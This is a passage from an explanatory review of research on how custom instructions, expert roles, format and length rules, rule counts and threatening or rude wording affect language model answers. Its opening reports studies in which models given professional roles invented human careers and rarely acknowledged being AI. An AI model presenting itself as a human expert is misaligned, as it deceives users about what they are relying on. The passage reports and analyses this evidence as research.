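The prompts encouraged this by giving the model a human past. Diep tested only one wording per profession, so a prompt like "You are an expert in neurosurgery" might have a weaker effect. Diep also never asked the models directly whether they were AIs, so the low figures do not mean that the models would have denied being AIs.

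Across the four professional roles, DeepSeek-V3 acknowledged being an AI in 74.2% of answers, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 2.8%. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge it more often. The version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering acknowledged being an AI in 24.4% of answers, compared with 73.0% for the version that does not. Diep tested no closed models, such as Claude or Gemini.

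In a second experiment, Diep kept the neurosurgeon role and changed the wording around it. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised the rate at which models acknowledged being an AI only from 22.7% to 26.2%. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. Changing "You are" to "You are roleplaying as" lowered it to 12.4%. The true-nature instruction raised the rate by more than 10 points in 12 of the 16 models, but it made almost no difference to the two Gemma models, which still acknowledged being an AI in less than 3% of answers.

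An invented career is a bigger problem when a developer writes the role and someone else reads the answers, because people who write their own custom instructions know they are talking to a program.

Warnings can also depend on who the user appears to be. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. When the question appeared to come from a patient or caregiver, 95% of answers recommended consulting a professional, and 14% included a statement such as "I am not a doctor". When it appeared to come from a clinician, the figures were 66% and 6%. A user who saves "I am a nurse" as a personal detail may therefore see fewer warnings, even without giving the model a role.

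### Do readers trust expert-sounding answers more?

People can trust an answer more just because it is longer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a GPT-4o model, and asked how likely each was to be correct. Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations than short ones, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, both with long explanations, they would rate the correct one higher about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

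Readers were also much less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure". In a simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, showing such wording only when the model's own probabilities were low made readers' confidence a better guide to accuracy. Instructions against hedging, such as AutoExpert's ban on disclaimers, could remove a useful signal if the model hedges when it is more likely to be wrong.

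They did not test expert roles, and evidence on an expert manner is more limited. Diep cites an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which an authoritative style increased trust, and warning people beforehand about possible errors did not reduce it. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot whose visible "thinking" emphasized expertise. Many described it as trustworthy and competent, and some said they were more willing to follow its advice. Others felt dismissed and did not want to discuss their feelings with it.

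*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports that readers trusted expert advice more than AI advice and were more inclined to rely on it. Both differences were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Readers also found the expert advice much easier to read, so clearer writing may explain part of the trust. Expert roles made GPT-4o mini's answers less clear, so a role may not reproduce that advantage.

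A disclaimer may do little to correct misplaced trust. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people rated their trust in paragraphs of advice at 3.94 out of 5 on average, and generally found the advice credible whichever disclaimer came with it.

People may also fail to learn from experience that an assistant is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer reasoning questions, discuss five of them with a chatbot and then reconsider their answers. Some had a helpful chatbot, which always argued for the correct answer, and others had an unhelpful one, which always argued for the wrong answer. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned how reliable their chatbot was, and relied on the helpful one 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful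 chatbot persuaded people 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, a difference that Jones and colleagues do not treat as meaningful.

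## Do rules on format and length make answers worse?

They can, mainly when a rule cuts or shortens the reasoning a model would otherwise write before its answer. In tests so far, asking newer commercial models for a particular format has made their answers little or no worse. Asking for short answers is riskier, and one such request caused problems even for Claude Opus 4.7.

### Asking, enforcing and shortening

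A user who saves "Use bullet points" or "Answer in JSON" is asking for a format in words, and the model may still break the rule. JSON is a notation that puts each piece of information in a labelled field so a program can read it.

A developer can also enforce a format through constrained decoding. At each step, a program works out which tokens the format allows, sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the probabilities of the allowed tokens so that they total 1. Suppose the format requires a number next, and the model gives "Let" a probability of 0.6, "4" a probability of 0.3 and "5" a probability of 0.1. The program removes "Let" and divides the other two probabilities by 0.4, their total, so "4" rises to 0.75 and "5" to 0.25. Custom instructions can't do this, because the software that runs the model enforces the format.

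A length rule such as "Keep answers under 150 words" deliberately limits how much the model writes, but a format rule can do so by accident. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), adding a ban on commas to a request cut Llama 3.1 8B's answer from 685 tokens to 297 and made it 27% less comprehensive.

### A rule that puts the answer first

Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours of her week and 1.2 times as much for overtime. How much does she earn in a week of 45 hours? Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, use this problem to show how a format can lead a model astray. Here are two JSON formats for the reply:

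> {"reason": "40 × 10 = 400. Overtime pays 12 an hour, and 5 × 12 = 60. 400 + 60 = 460.", "answer": 460}
>
> {"answer": 460, "reason": "40 × 10 = 400. Overtime pays 12 an hour, and 5 × 12 = 60. 400 + 60 = 460."}

Both versions contain the same words, but a model writes from left to right. If the reason comes first, the model has already written 400 and 60 when it reaches the answer, and only has to add them. If the answer comes first, it has to produce 460 right after the label. If it writes 450 instead, the explanation comes too late to help, and the model may even use it to justify the mistake.

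In the notation used earlier, with r for the reasoning and a for the answer, the probability of the whole reply is

reason first: p(r | s, x) · p(a | s, x, r)

answer first: p(a | s, x) · p(r | s, x, a)

Only the first line has an answer that depends on the reasoning. In ordinary prose, a saved rule like "Start with the answer, then explain" also keeps the answer from depending on the reasoning, unless the model reasons out of sight before it begins the visible reply.

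Requiring a model to answer with a function call, a message that another program can act on, can stop it from writing out any reasoning. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o mini had to answer hard maths problems this way. It wrote only the values for the call, with no working, and its accuracy fell to 10%, from about 60% with an ordinary step-by-step prompt.

### The dispute of 2024

Tam and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two small open models on reasoning and classification tasks. On the reasoning tasks, models usually did best in free text and worst in JSON mode, a setting that makes the output valid JSON. The gap was especially clear when models had to join the last letters of several names. But on that task, every GPT-3.5 reply in JSON mode put the answer before the reason, so the result shows the effect of answering first more than the effect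 of JSON.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-3.5 scored 76.0% in free text and 74.7% when simply asked for JSON. When the prompt also specified the fields, its score fell to 49.3%. Claude 3 Haiku's score fell much further, from 87.0% to 23.4%. But the scoring program could not read 60% of its JSON replies, so it may have lost more marks through broken punctuation than through wrong arithmetic.

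On classification tasks, by contrast, JSON mode considerably improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy at choosing among 49 possible diseases, and it was generally competitive on the other tasks. Choosing from a list needs less written reasoning, and a strict format discourages answers that are not on the list.

On 20 November 2024, .txt, a company that makes software for enforcing formats, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected that the prompts for free text and for JSON differed in much more than the format. One JSON-mode prompt told Llama 3 8B that it "must use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt wrote new prompts that showed the required fields, with the reasoning first, and reran the three reasoning tasks on that model. Enforced JSON did slightly better than unenforced output on all three: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on last letters,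 and 44% against 41% on tracking objects that people swap.

The company had a commercial interest in that result, but Castillo (2024), an independent programmer, reproduced it in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*. Castillo also noticed that on two of the tasks, Kurt's unenforced prompt had asked for JSON as well. Kurt had therefore measured what enforcement adds to a request for JSON, while Tam and colleagues had mostly compared JSON with free text, so both results could be right.

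Castillo then compared enforced JSON with real free text, using prompts that were as similar as possible. Llama 3 8B did about equally well with either, and so did GPT-4o mini on two of the tasks. But on the swapped-objects task, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 95.1% in free text to 89.8% with enforced JSON. With three worked examples in the prompt, it fell from 92.7% to 65.9%. Better prompts removed most of the loss that Tam and colleagues reported, but not all of it.

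### What a request for a format costs

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, and four commercial ones on competition maths, GPQA Diamond and logic puzzles. Each model answered in free text and in four formats: JSON, XML (which marks fields with tags), Markdown (used in chat products for headings and lists) and LaTeX (used for scientific documents). All four formats left room for reasoning before the answer. The table shows averages over the three benchmarks and the formats tested, with hidden reasoning switched off.

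| Model | Free text | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
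| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The six open models, listed first, averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when asked for a format and 55.7% when the software also enforced it. Asking for the format accounts for 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost, or 72%. Enforcement raised the share of replies in a valid format from 56% to 92%, which is why developers use it, but the extra valid replies were no more accurate.

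Asking for JSON lowered the open models' scores by an average of 5.1 points, and asking for Markdown lowered them by 2.9. The Markdown test is the closest to everyday custom instructions, although it required only two headings, one for the reasoning and one for the answer.

Among the commercial models, only the oldest, GPT-5 nano, lost accuracy when asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast became more accurate, mostly on the logic puzzles, where a required reasoning field seemed to make them work through the clues more reliably. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the companies trained these models specifically on structured output or just trained them better overall. All four commercial models are small or inexpensive, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

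Lee and colleagues point to length to explain why asking for a format can hurt even when there is a field for reasoning. In 71% of their comparisons, the formatted reply was shorter than the free one, typically by 162 tokens. Correct answers turned into wrong ones least often when the length hardly changed, and more than 40% of the time when the reply became much shorter or much longer. Skipped steps would explain the losses in the shorter replies. But in *Capacity, Not Format*, a detailed JSON instruction lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 26 points even though its replies were somewhat longer than the step-by-step ones. Keeping track of a format may also interfere with the reasoning.

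Format rules can affect writing too. When five models had to write in LaTeX, an LLM judge scored their texts 5 to 16 points lower. Removing the LaTeX commands before judging made little difference, so their presence in the text doesn't explain most of the drop.

### Does enforcement do the damage?

Verma (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in the book *Inference for Reasoning Models*. Verma gave three open models 200 GSM8K problems, five times each, again without hidden reasoning.

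| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for JSON raised the scores of two models, by 4.2 and 5.7 points, and lowered the third by 3.4. Enforcing it then cost Qwen 1.2 points, gpt-oss 4.4 and Llama 25.3. (Verma describes the gpt-oss result as noisy.)

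The difficulty of the problems probably explains part of the disagreement. Both experiments tested Qwen3-8B, and asking it for JSON lowered its score by 9.1 points on competition maths but raised it by 4.2 on Verma's grade-school problems. Competition problems need more working, so a format that disrupts the working can do more harm.

Verma's case against enforcement also depends heavily on one model. Without Llama, enforcement lowered scores by 1.2 and 4.4 points, which isn't far from the average of 1.6 that Lee and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues did not test Llama 3.1 8B, but they saw a similar collapse in GPT-5.4 nano, which lost 59 points on competition maths with enforced XML because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. It lost nothing on the same problems with enforced JSON. Enforcement seems to lower scores slightly for most models and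 drastically for a few combinations of model and format.

The chapter doesn't include the exact JSON format, so we can't rule out that an unsuitable format contributed to Llama's drop in score. The format can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen scored 93.9% with the same one. Reading Llama's wrong answers would show whether it skipped the reasoning, left it unfinished or made calculation errors.

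Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, side with Lee and colleagues. In their tests of open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, enforcement matched or improved accuracy as long as the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. They also prove that enforcement can't hurt under certain conditions. If y* is the correct answer and the format allows it, then

p_enforced(y*) = p(y*) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

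Each Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step in generating the correct answer. In the example with "Let", Z was 0.4, and the probability of "4" rose from 0.3 to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. No Z can exceed 1, so dividing by Z never makes the correct answer less probable.

The proof assumes that the reasoning is already written and that enforcement affects only the answer. When the software also enforces the format of the reasoning, as it does for a JSON reply with a "reason" field, it can make the reasoning better or worse, so a loss like Llama's would not contradict the proof. The largest gains that Nguyen and colleagues report, up to 17.4 points, came from giving the software information beyond the format, such as that the answer must have exactly four letters.

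Their results suggest that experiments also disagree because they word their prompts differently. On the last-letter task with enforced JSON, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77% across three wordings of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 27 points, so two researchers who each tested a different wording could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Lee and colleagues have the broader evidence, with more models, harder tasks and four formats. They found that most of the harm to answers comes from requesting a format, and this is the safer general rule for open models. But a developer who enforces a format still needs to check whether the particular model's answers get sharply worse.

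### Reasoning first, format afterwards

If a format makes answers worse by interfering with reasoning, it should help to let the model reason before it has to apply the format. Lee and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with the open models.

In the first, the model answered in free text, with no format mentioned, and then converted its answer to the required format in a second step. Compared with answering in that format directly, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and lowered it in two. It also recovered much of the lost writing quality, but it uses about twice as many tokens and takes longer.

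Some of these scores were higher than the scores for the original free-text answers. For example, converting Qwen3-8B's answers raised its GPQA score by 7 points. Either the second step corrected or completed some answers, or the scoring program missed correct answers in the free text. If the program missed correct answers, the free-text scores are too low, and requiring a format lowers scores by more than the table suggests.

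The other way was to switch on hidden reasoning, which many current models use by default. Accuracy rose significantly in 43 of the 72 combinations and fell in 11. Hidden reasoning helps with hard problems in any format, so a fairer comparison is with free-text answers that also followed hidden reasoning. Compared with those, no model lost more than about 3 points on any of the three benchmarks. The models hardly mentioned the format in their hidden reasoning, which was about as long as it was before free-text answers. Writing still scored 6 to 19 points lower in LaTeX, even with hidden reasoning.

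Developers who need an enforced format can also separate reasoning from formatting in one step. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), the model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, and the software enforces the format from that point. Nguyen and colleagues found that this added fewer than 15 tokens to a reply.

Chat users can save a rule like "Work through the problem first, then give the result under a heading", or they can get the answer first and ask for a table in the next message. Describing the format in more detail helps less. When Lee and colleagues added full specifications and worked examples to their prompts, most of the loss in answer quality remained.

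### Short answers

Asking a model to be brief can make it more likely to accept a false story. In *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the testing company Giskard gave 17 models 876 questions based on satirical news in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. A model failed if it treated the satire as fact, for instance by describing a secret agreement with Italy.

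About half of the questions came with a neutral system prompt or none, and the rest came with a request to answer briefly or "in a few words". Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse when asked to be brief, with drops of up to 20%. These included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B showed no clear change. Both sets of prompts included one that called the model an expert at answering questions, so an expert role doesn't explain the difference.

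In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's own account of the test, Dora (2025) suggests that a good rebuttal needs more words than a short answer allows. That may be part of the reason, but a rebuttal can be as short as "That story was satire". Asking for a short answer may also make the exchange look like a quiz, in which every question has a simple answer. The result applies to questions with a false premise and is little evidence of how brevity affects answers to ordinary factual questions. Someone who wants short answers could add "but always tell me if my question rests on a mistake", although Le Jeune and colleagues did not test this.

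In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) asked four large open models to solve maths problems in under 50 words and answer reading questions in under 10. Their accuracy rose by 26 percentage points, from 40% to about 66%, while that of three small models fell by 3 points. Hakim attributes the gain to large models making mistakes when they elaborate too much.

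However, Hakim used only 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems, chosen because large models had done worse on them than small ones. Almost any change to the prompt would tend to look good on problems selected this way. Suppose a model gets half of a set of borderline questions right, more or less by luck. If we keep only the questions it got wrong and ask them again in new words, its score could rise from 0% to 50% even though the new wording is no better. Hakim did not try the short prompts on the other 1,370 problems, where large models had more correct answers to lose. Hakim also reports that accuracy fell in both large and small models when they had to give the final answer without any working.

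In the most recent case, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, on 16 April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write too much. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the line told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained about Claude Code's quality, staff ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure each one's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

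The drop was small and appeared in only one of the evaluations, and Anthropic says the line caused it in combination with other changes to the prompt. Still, it happened in capable models that could use hidden reasoning, even though the line restricted only their visible text. Anthropic doesn't explain how restricting that text affected the code. The model's short notes between steps may help it keep track of a long task, in which case limiting them to 25 words would remove some of its reasoning.

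## What happens when a role, many rules and pressure are combined?

Instructions can affect answers differently in combination than their separate effects suggest. The main experiment on this tested older OpenAI models on writing short programs, and its largest effect depends heavily on one low score. The evidence that models break more rules as the list of rules gets longer is much firmer. Threats and rudeness don't reliably improve answers.

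### A role, a format and urgency

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested all 27 combinations of three formats (none, JSON and XML), three roles (none, a developer, and a senior Python developer with 15 years' experience) and three levels of urgency. The moderate level of urgency asked for thoroughness and accuracy, while the extreme level described a production outage with jobs at stake. With each prompt, each of five OpenAI models answered 164 short Python problems once, and a program ran hundreds of tests on every answer.

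If the parts act independently, their separate effects should add up. The interaction, I, is the difference between the actual score and that sum:

I = Y_actual − (Y_base + D_format + D_role + D_urgency)

Y_base is the score with none of the parts, Y_actual is the score with all three, and each D is the change from adding one part alone. The table shows GPT-4o mini's results for JSON, the senior role and moderate urgency. The scores for the role alone and urgency alone are calculated from the paper's predictions for other combinations.

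| Prompt | Problems solved | Score | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 121 | 73.8% | – |
| JSON only | 130 | 79.3% | +5.5 |
| Senior role only | 117 | 71.3% | −2.4 |
| Moderate urgency only | 135 | 82.3% | +8.5 |
| All three, predicted | 140 | 85.4% | +11.6 |
| All three, actual | 120 | 73.2% | −0.6 |

The interaction is therefore

I = 73.2 − (73.8 + 5.5 − 2.4 + 8.5) = −12.2 points

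This was the largest interaction in the experiment. The full prompt solved only one problem fewer than the baseline with no instructions, so the 12.2 points are not a drop from that baseline. They reflect the loss of the gains that JSON and urgency had each produced separately.

For GPT-4o mini, the interaction averaged −7.6 points and was negative in all eight combinations that had a format, a role and urgency. It averaged −4.2 points for GPT-4o and slightly above zero for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The best and worst prompts for these last two models were less than 7 points apart. Jadhav and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's efforts to make GPT-4.1 better at following instructions. The role made little difference on average, at most 1.7 points in any of the four models.

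The eight negative results for GPT-4o mini are not independent evidence, because every prediction depends on the same baseline. The formula can also be written as

prediction = format alone + role alone + urgency alone − 2 × baseline

If the baseline is 3 points too low by chance, every prediction is 6 points too high. GPT-4o mini's baseline was 73.8%, well below its average of 78.5% over all 27 prompts. With a baseline of 78.5% and the same other scores, the interaction would have been about −3 points instead of −12.2.

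The baseline score may have been low because that prompt seems to have contained only the start of a function, without a sentence asking for anything. Any added instruction could have made the request clearer. The results for o3-mini, a reasoning model, fit this explanation. It solved 59.8% of the problems with the baseline prompt and between 77% and 92% with every other prompt, averaging about 88% with either JSON or XML. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that a structured format complements the model's hidden reasoning. But adding a role or urgency without any format also raised the score by at least 17 points, so the bare baseline prompt probably explains part of the gap.

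Separate gains can also overlap. If the JSON and urgency instructions each help a model solve the same five problems, combining them gains five problems, not ten, even though neither instruction interferes with the other. For GPT-4o, the formula predicted a score of 94.5% for two of the combinations with XML, higher than any model scored in the experiment.

GPT-4o mini did worse with all three parts than with JSON alone. Overlap can't explain this, though chance might (p = 0.076). The score also dropped when JSON was combined with just one other part, to an average of about 75.4% (calculated from the published averages).

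A length limit may also have contributed, because every model except o3-mini had to finish its answer within 512 tokens. A request for thoroughness can lead to comments and explanations, and JSON needs extra characters for every line break, so an answer might fit within the limit under either instruction alone but not under both. The program would then be cut off and fail its tests, which would look like an interaction between the instructions. Jadhav and colleagues do not report how many answers reached the limit. GPT-4.1's performance did not drop under the same limit, but it may have written shorter answers. A rerun with a higher limit would show whether the limit mattered.

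### How many rules can a model follow?

Eliav, whose comparison of system prompts and user messages was discussed earlier, had five models write short essays, each with a list of 10 to 160 rules to follow. Every list included the same five rules, such as an exact closing sentence and a word-count range. The other rules required or banned particular words. The table shows the share of essays that obeyed every rule.

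| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Eliav advises redesigning a prompt at about 40 rules, because every model's performance is declining steeply by then and better wording is unlikely to help. Eliav recommends splitting the rules over several messages or checking the answer in a separate step, but tested neither.

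A model can score 0% here and still obey most of the rules, because only essays that obey every rule count. If it obeys each rule with probability p, independently of the others, it obeys all n rules with probability pⁿ. Claude Sonnet 5's 23.8% with 40 rules implies a p of about 0.965, or an average of one or two broken rules per essay. With 80 rules, the same p would give a perfect essay about 6% of the time. Sonnet 5 wrote none in 160 attempts, so it was probably less likely to obey each rule when there were 80.

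The limit of 40 therefore matters most to a developer whose program fails if a single rule is broken. ChatGPT's limit of 5,000 characters leaves room for about 60 rules of 80 characters each. But someone who saves that many may not mind if an answer breaks two of them, and many saved rules apply only to certain questions.

Where the rules were placed had a smaller effect than how many there were. Moving a list of 160 rules between the system prompt and the user's message changed the share of rules obeyed by at most 8.7 percentage points, with the largest change in Gemini.

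Models can follow far fewer rules at once when the rules are harder. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between 1 and 12 rules, such as avoiding a certain letter, writing an exact number of paragraphs, or including a sentence that correctly states its own word count. With seven rules, even the best model, GPT-5.5, obeyed all of them less than half the time. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six rules, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Some scores may be too low, because three models often left out the tags that marked their answer, and the scoring program then checked the whole reply instead of only the answer.

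Across all the models, the average chance of obeying any one of k rules was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

With eight rules, the average rate of obeying each rule works out to 41%, but models obeyed all eight only 5.7% of the time. If a single model had a 41% chance of obeying each rule, independently of the others, it would obey all eight less than 0.1% of the time, so the strongest models must account for much of the 5.7%.

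Vasileva found that whether a model broke one rule had little to do with whether it broke another, so users can't avoid the problem by choosing rules that go well together. Telling the model to plan its answer first didn't help. Letting it correct its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the number of rules it could follow by only one or two.

Vasileva based these scores only on lists whose rules could all be obeyed at once. Real lists can contain contradictions. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) drew lists at random from 22 instructions that a program could check. Three models obeyed a single instruction about 96% of the time. When given 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5 mini 20%.

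Some of that decline was unavoidable. An answer in valid JSON cannot satisfy nine of the other instructions, and a random list of 20 out of 22 includes the JSON instruction 91% of the time. In one list of eight, GPT-5 mini produced valid JSON and so omitted the required "Assumptions" heading and the final line starting with "Summary:". *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) also found that conflicts between instructions partly explain why obedience falls as lists grow to ten. Vasileva's results show that obedience falls steeply even without contradictions.

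Anand and Chattaraj then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each list once, grouping related instructions, merging overlapping ones and specifying which took priority in a conflict. For lists of 8 to 20 instructions, this improved instruction-following by 11.0 points for GPT-5 mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made no clear difference for Sonnet itself. Users of a strong model may therefore gain little from having their instructions rewritten, though a rewrite can still reveal contradictions.

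Models are getting much better at following simple rules. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, a 2025 test, the best models followed 68% of 500 instructions, each to include a particular word in a business report. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a tenfold improvement in 2026 models. This doesn't contradict Eliav's results, because Arize measures the share of rules obeyed, while Eliav counts only answers that obey every rule.

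*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) tested how many rules an older model, GPT-4o mini, could follow when each rule was to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. So the number of rules a model can follow also depends on how often each one applies, and a ban on a rare word is easier to follow than a rule about every sentence.

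The order of the rules can matter in long lists, but the effect again varies by model. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models followed early rules more reliably, while Claude and Gemini models did better on later ones. Vasileva found that order had almost no effect in lists of up to 12 rules.

Even a short list can suffer when the prompt also includes a role, as Ji and colleagues found.

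### Small changes in wording

A model that follows a rule in one wording may break it in another. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 541 requests with checkable rules and nine variants of each. Three variants rephrased the request, three added a harmless extra instruction, and three changed a detail such as the required number of words. A request counted as passed only if the model succeeded on the original and all nine variants.

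GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models, passed 95.9% of the original requests but only 78.4% of the full sets of ten. A very small Qwen model had the largest relative drop, 61.8%, falling from 58.0% to 22.2%.

Most of GPT-5's drop could come from having to succeed ten times. If it had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version, it would pass all ten 0.959¹⁰, or 66%, of the time. Its actual score was higher because its failures tended to fall on the same requests. To see how much the wording matters, we would need to compare these results with ten runs of the original request.

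The three kinds of variant had different effects. Adding a harmless instruction caused slightly more failures than rephrasing the request. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrased versions for 90.4% of the requests, but it passed the original and all three versions with an extra instruction for only 86.5%.

In a smaller test, Qwen3-8B sometimes failed when only the number in a rule changed, for example from "at most 600" words to "at most 610". So someone who rewrites a saved rule and gets a better answer on the next try may just have been lucky.

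### Tips, threats and rudeness

Threats and promised payments became popular through individual successes. The blogger minimaxir (2024) describes adding "or you will DIE" to a long list of rules for a chatbot in 2023, and later offering a model a tip in its system prompt. The model consistently followed the rules when offered the tip, but gave an unsatisfying answer without it. A few examples can't show that the tip was responsible, because a model's answers vary from run to run.

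The best-known result on rudeness is also from a very small test. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) put phrases of varying politeness before 50 multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 80.8% with very polite phrases to 84.8% with very rude ones (such as "Hey gofer, figure this out"), a difference of two questions. They ran the test ten times, which makes the scores for those 50 questions more precise but doesn't show what would happen with other questions.

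*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), a follow-up to the earlier paper of the same name, found that most of the advantage of rude phrases over polite ones disappeared. On 50 questions, GPT-4o scored 82.6% with very rude phrases and 82.2% with very polite ones. On 570 questions from MMLU, it scored 81.2% and 81.0%, respectively.

Threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you" had larger, mostly harmful effects on some models. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) reports another experiment with 570 MMLU questions, in which the models were told to write out their reasoning before answering. The table shows accuracy in both experiments.

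| Model | Neutral | Threat | Neutral, with reasoning | Threat, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 79.3% | 87.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 82.4% | 71.2% | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.7% | 90.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 64.2% | 88.3% | 87.0% |

Under threat, GPT-5 nano lost 11 points in the earlier experiment but none in the later one, where it was told to write out its reasoning. Writing out its reasoning may protect a model from the distraction, but the threats also differed. The later threat was that the model's "environment" would be "wiped and permanently terminated". Threats did not help consistently in either experiment, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model that gained from them in the earlier experiment, lost slightly in the later one.

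*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), by another group, found that neutral or very polite prompts did better than very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons and worse in only five. Gemini's accuracy was fairly stable across tones. Kumar and Dobariya, reviewing earlier work that includes a 2025 study by Meincke and colleagues, describe tone effects as real but inconsistent across models and tasks.

Kumar and Dobariya also report that tone changed the length of answers by up to 44.3%. Kumar told Fortune that rude and threatening language produces shorter answers and polite language longer ones (Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*). But the phrases differed in more than tone. The 44.3% is the difference in length between Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's answers to a polite request to "evaluate the text of this question carefully" and its answers to a neutral request for "the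 single letter" of the correct option. The rude phrase included an instruction not to give any extra text, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rudeness either. Even with that instruction, Flash Lite's answers were 35% longer than with the neutral phrase.

Urgency is just as hard to separate from the instructions that come with it. In the experiment by Jadhav and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged 80.8% without urgency, 86.2% with the moderate version and 83.5% with the extreme one. The moderate version also gave advice on how to do the work, asking for thoroughness and accuracy. The extreme version, a production emergency, made almost no difference to GPT-4.1, which averaged 88.7% without urgency and 89.1% with it.

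### Rules in long conversations

Models also break more rules as a conversation continues. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. The researchers took rules such as "Don't use any pronouns" from real chats and had an LLM judge check every reply. In a separate check, the judge was right about 94% of the time.

The study tested ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best. With a single rule, given in the first message, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first and last turns. With three rules given at the start, it fell by 38%. When users added the rules one at a time, it fell by 63%, though part of this drop reflects having more rules to obey by the end. Gemini's accuracy fell less, by up to 12% with one rule, 25% with three given at the start and 40% with three added one at a time.

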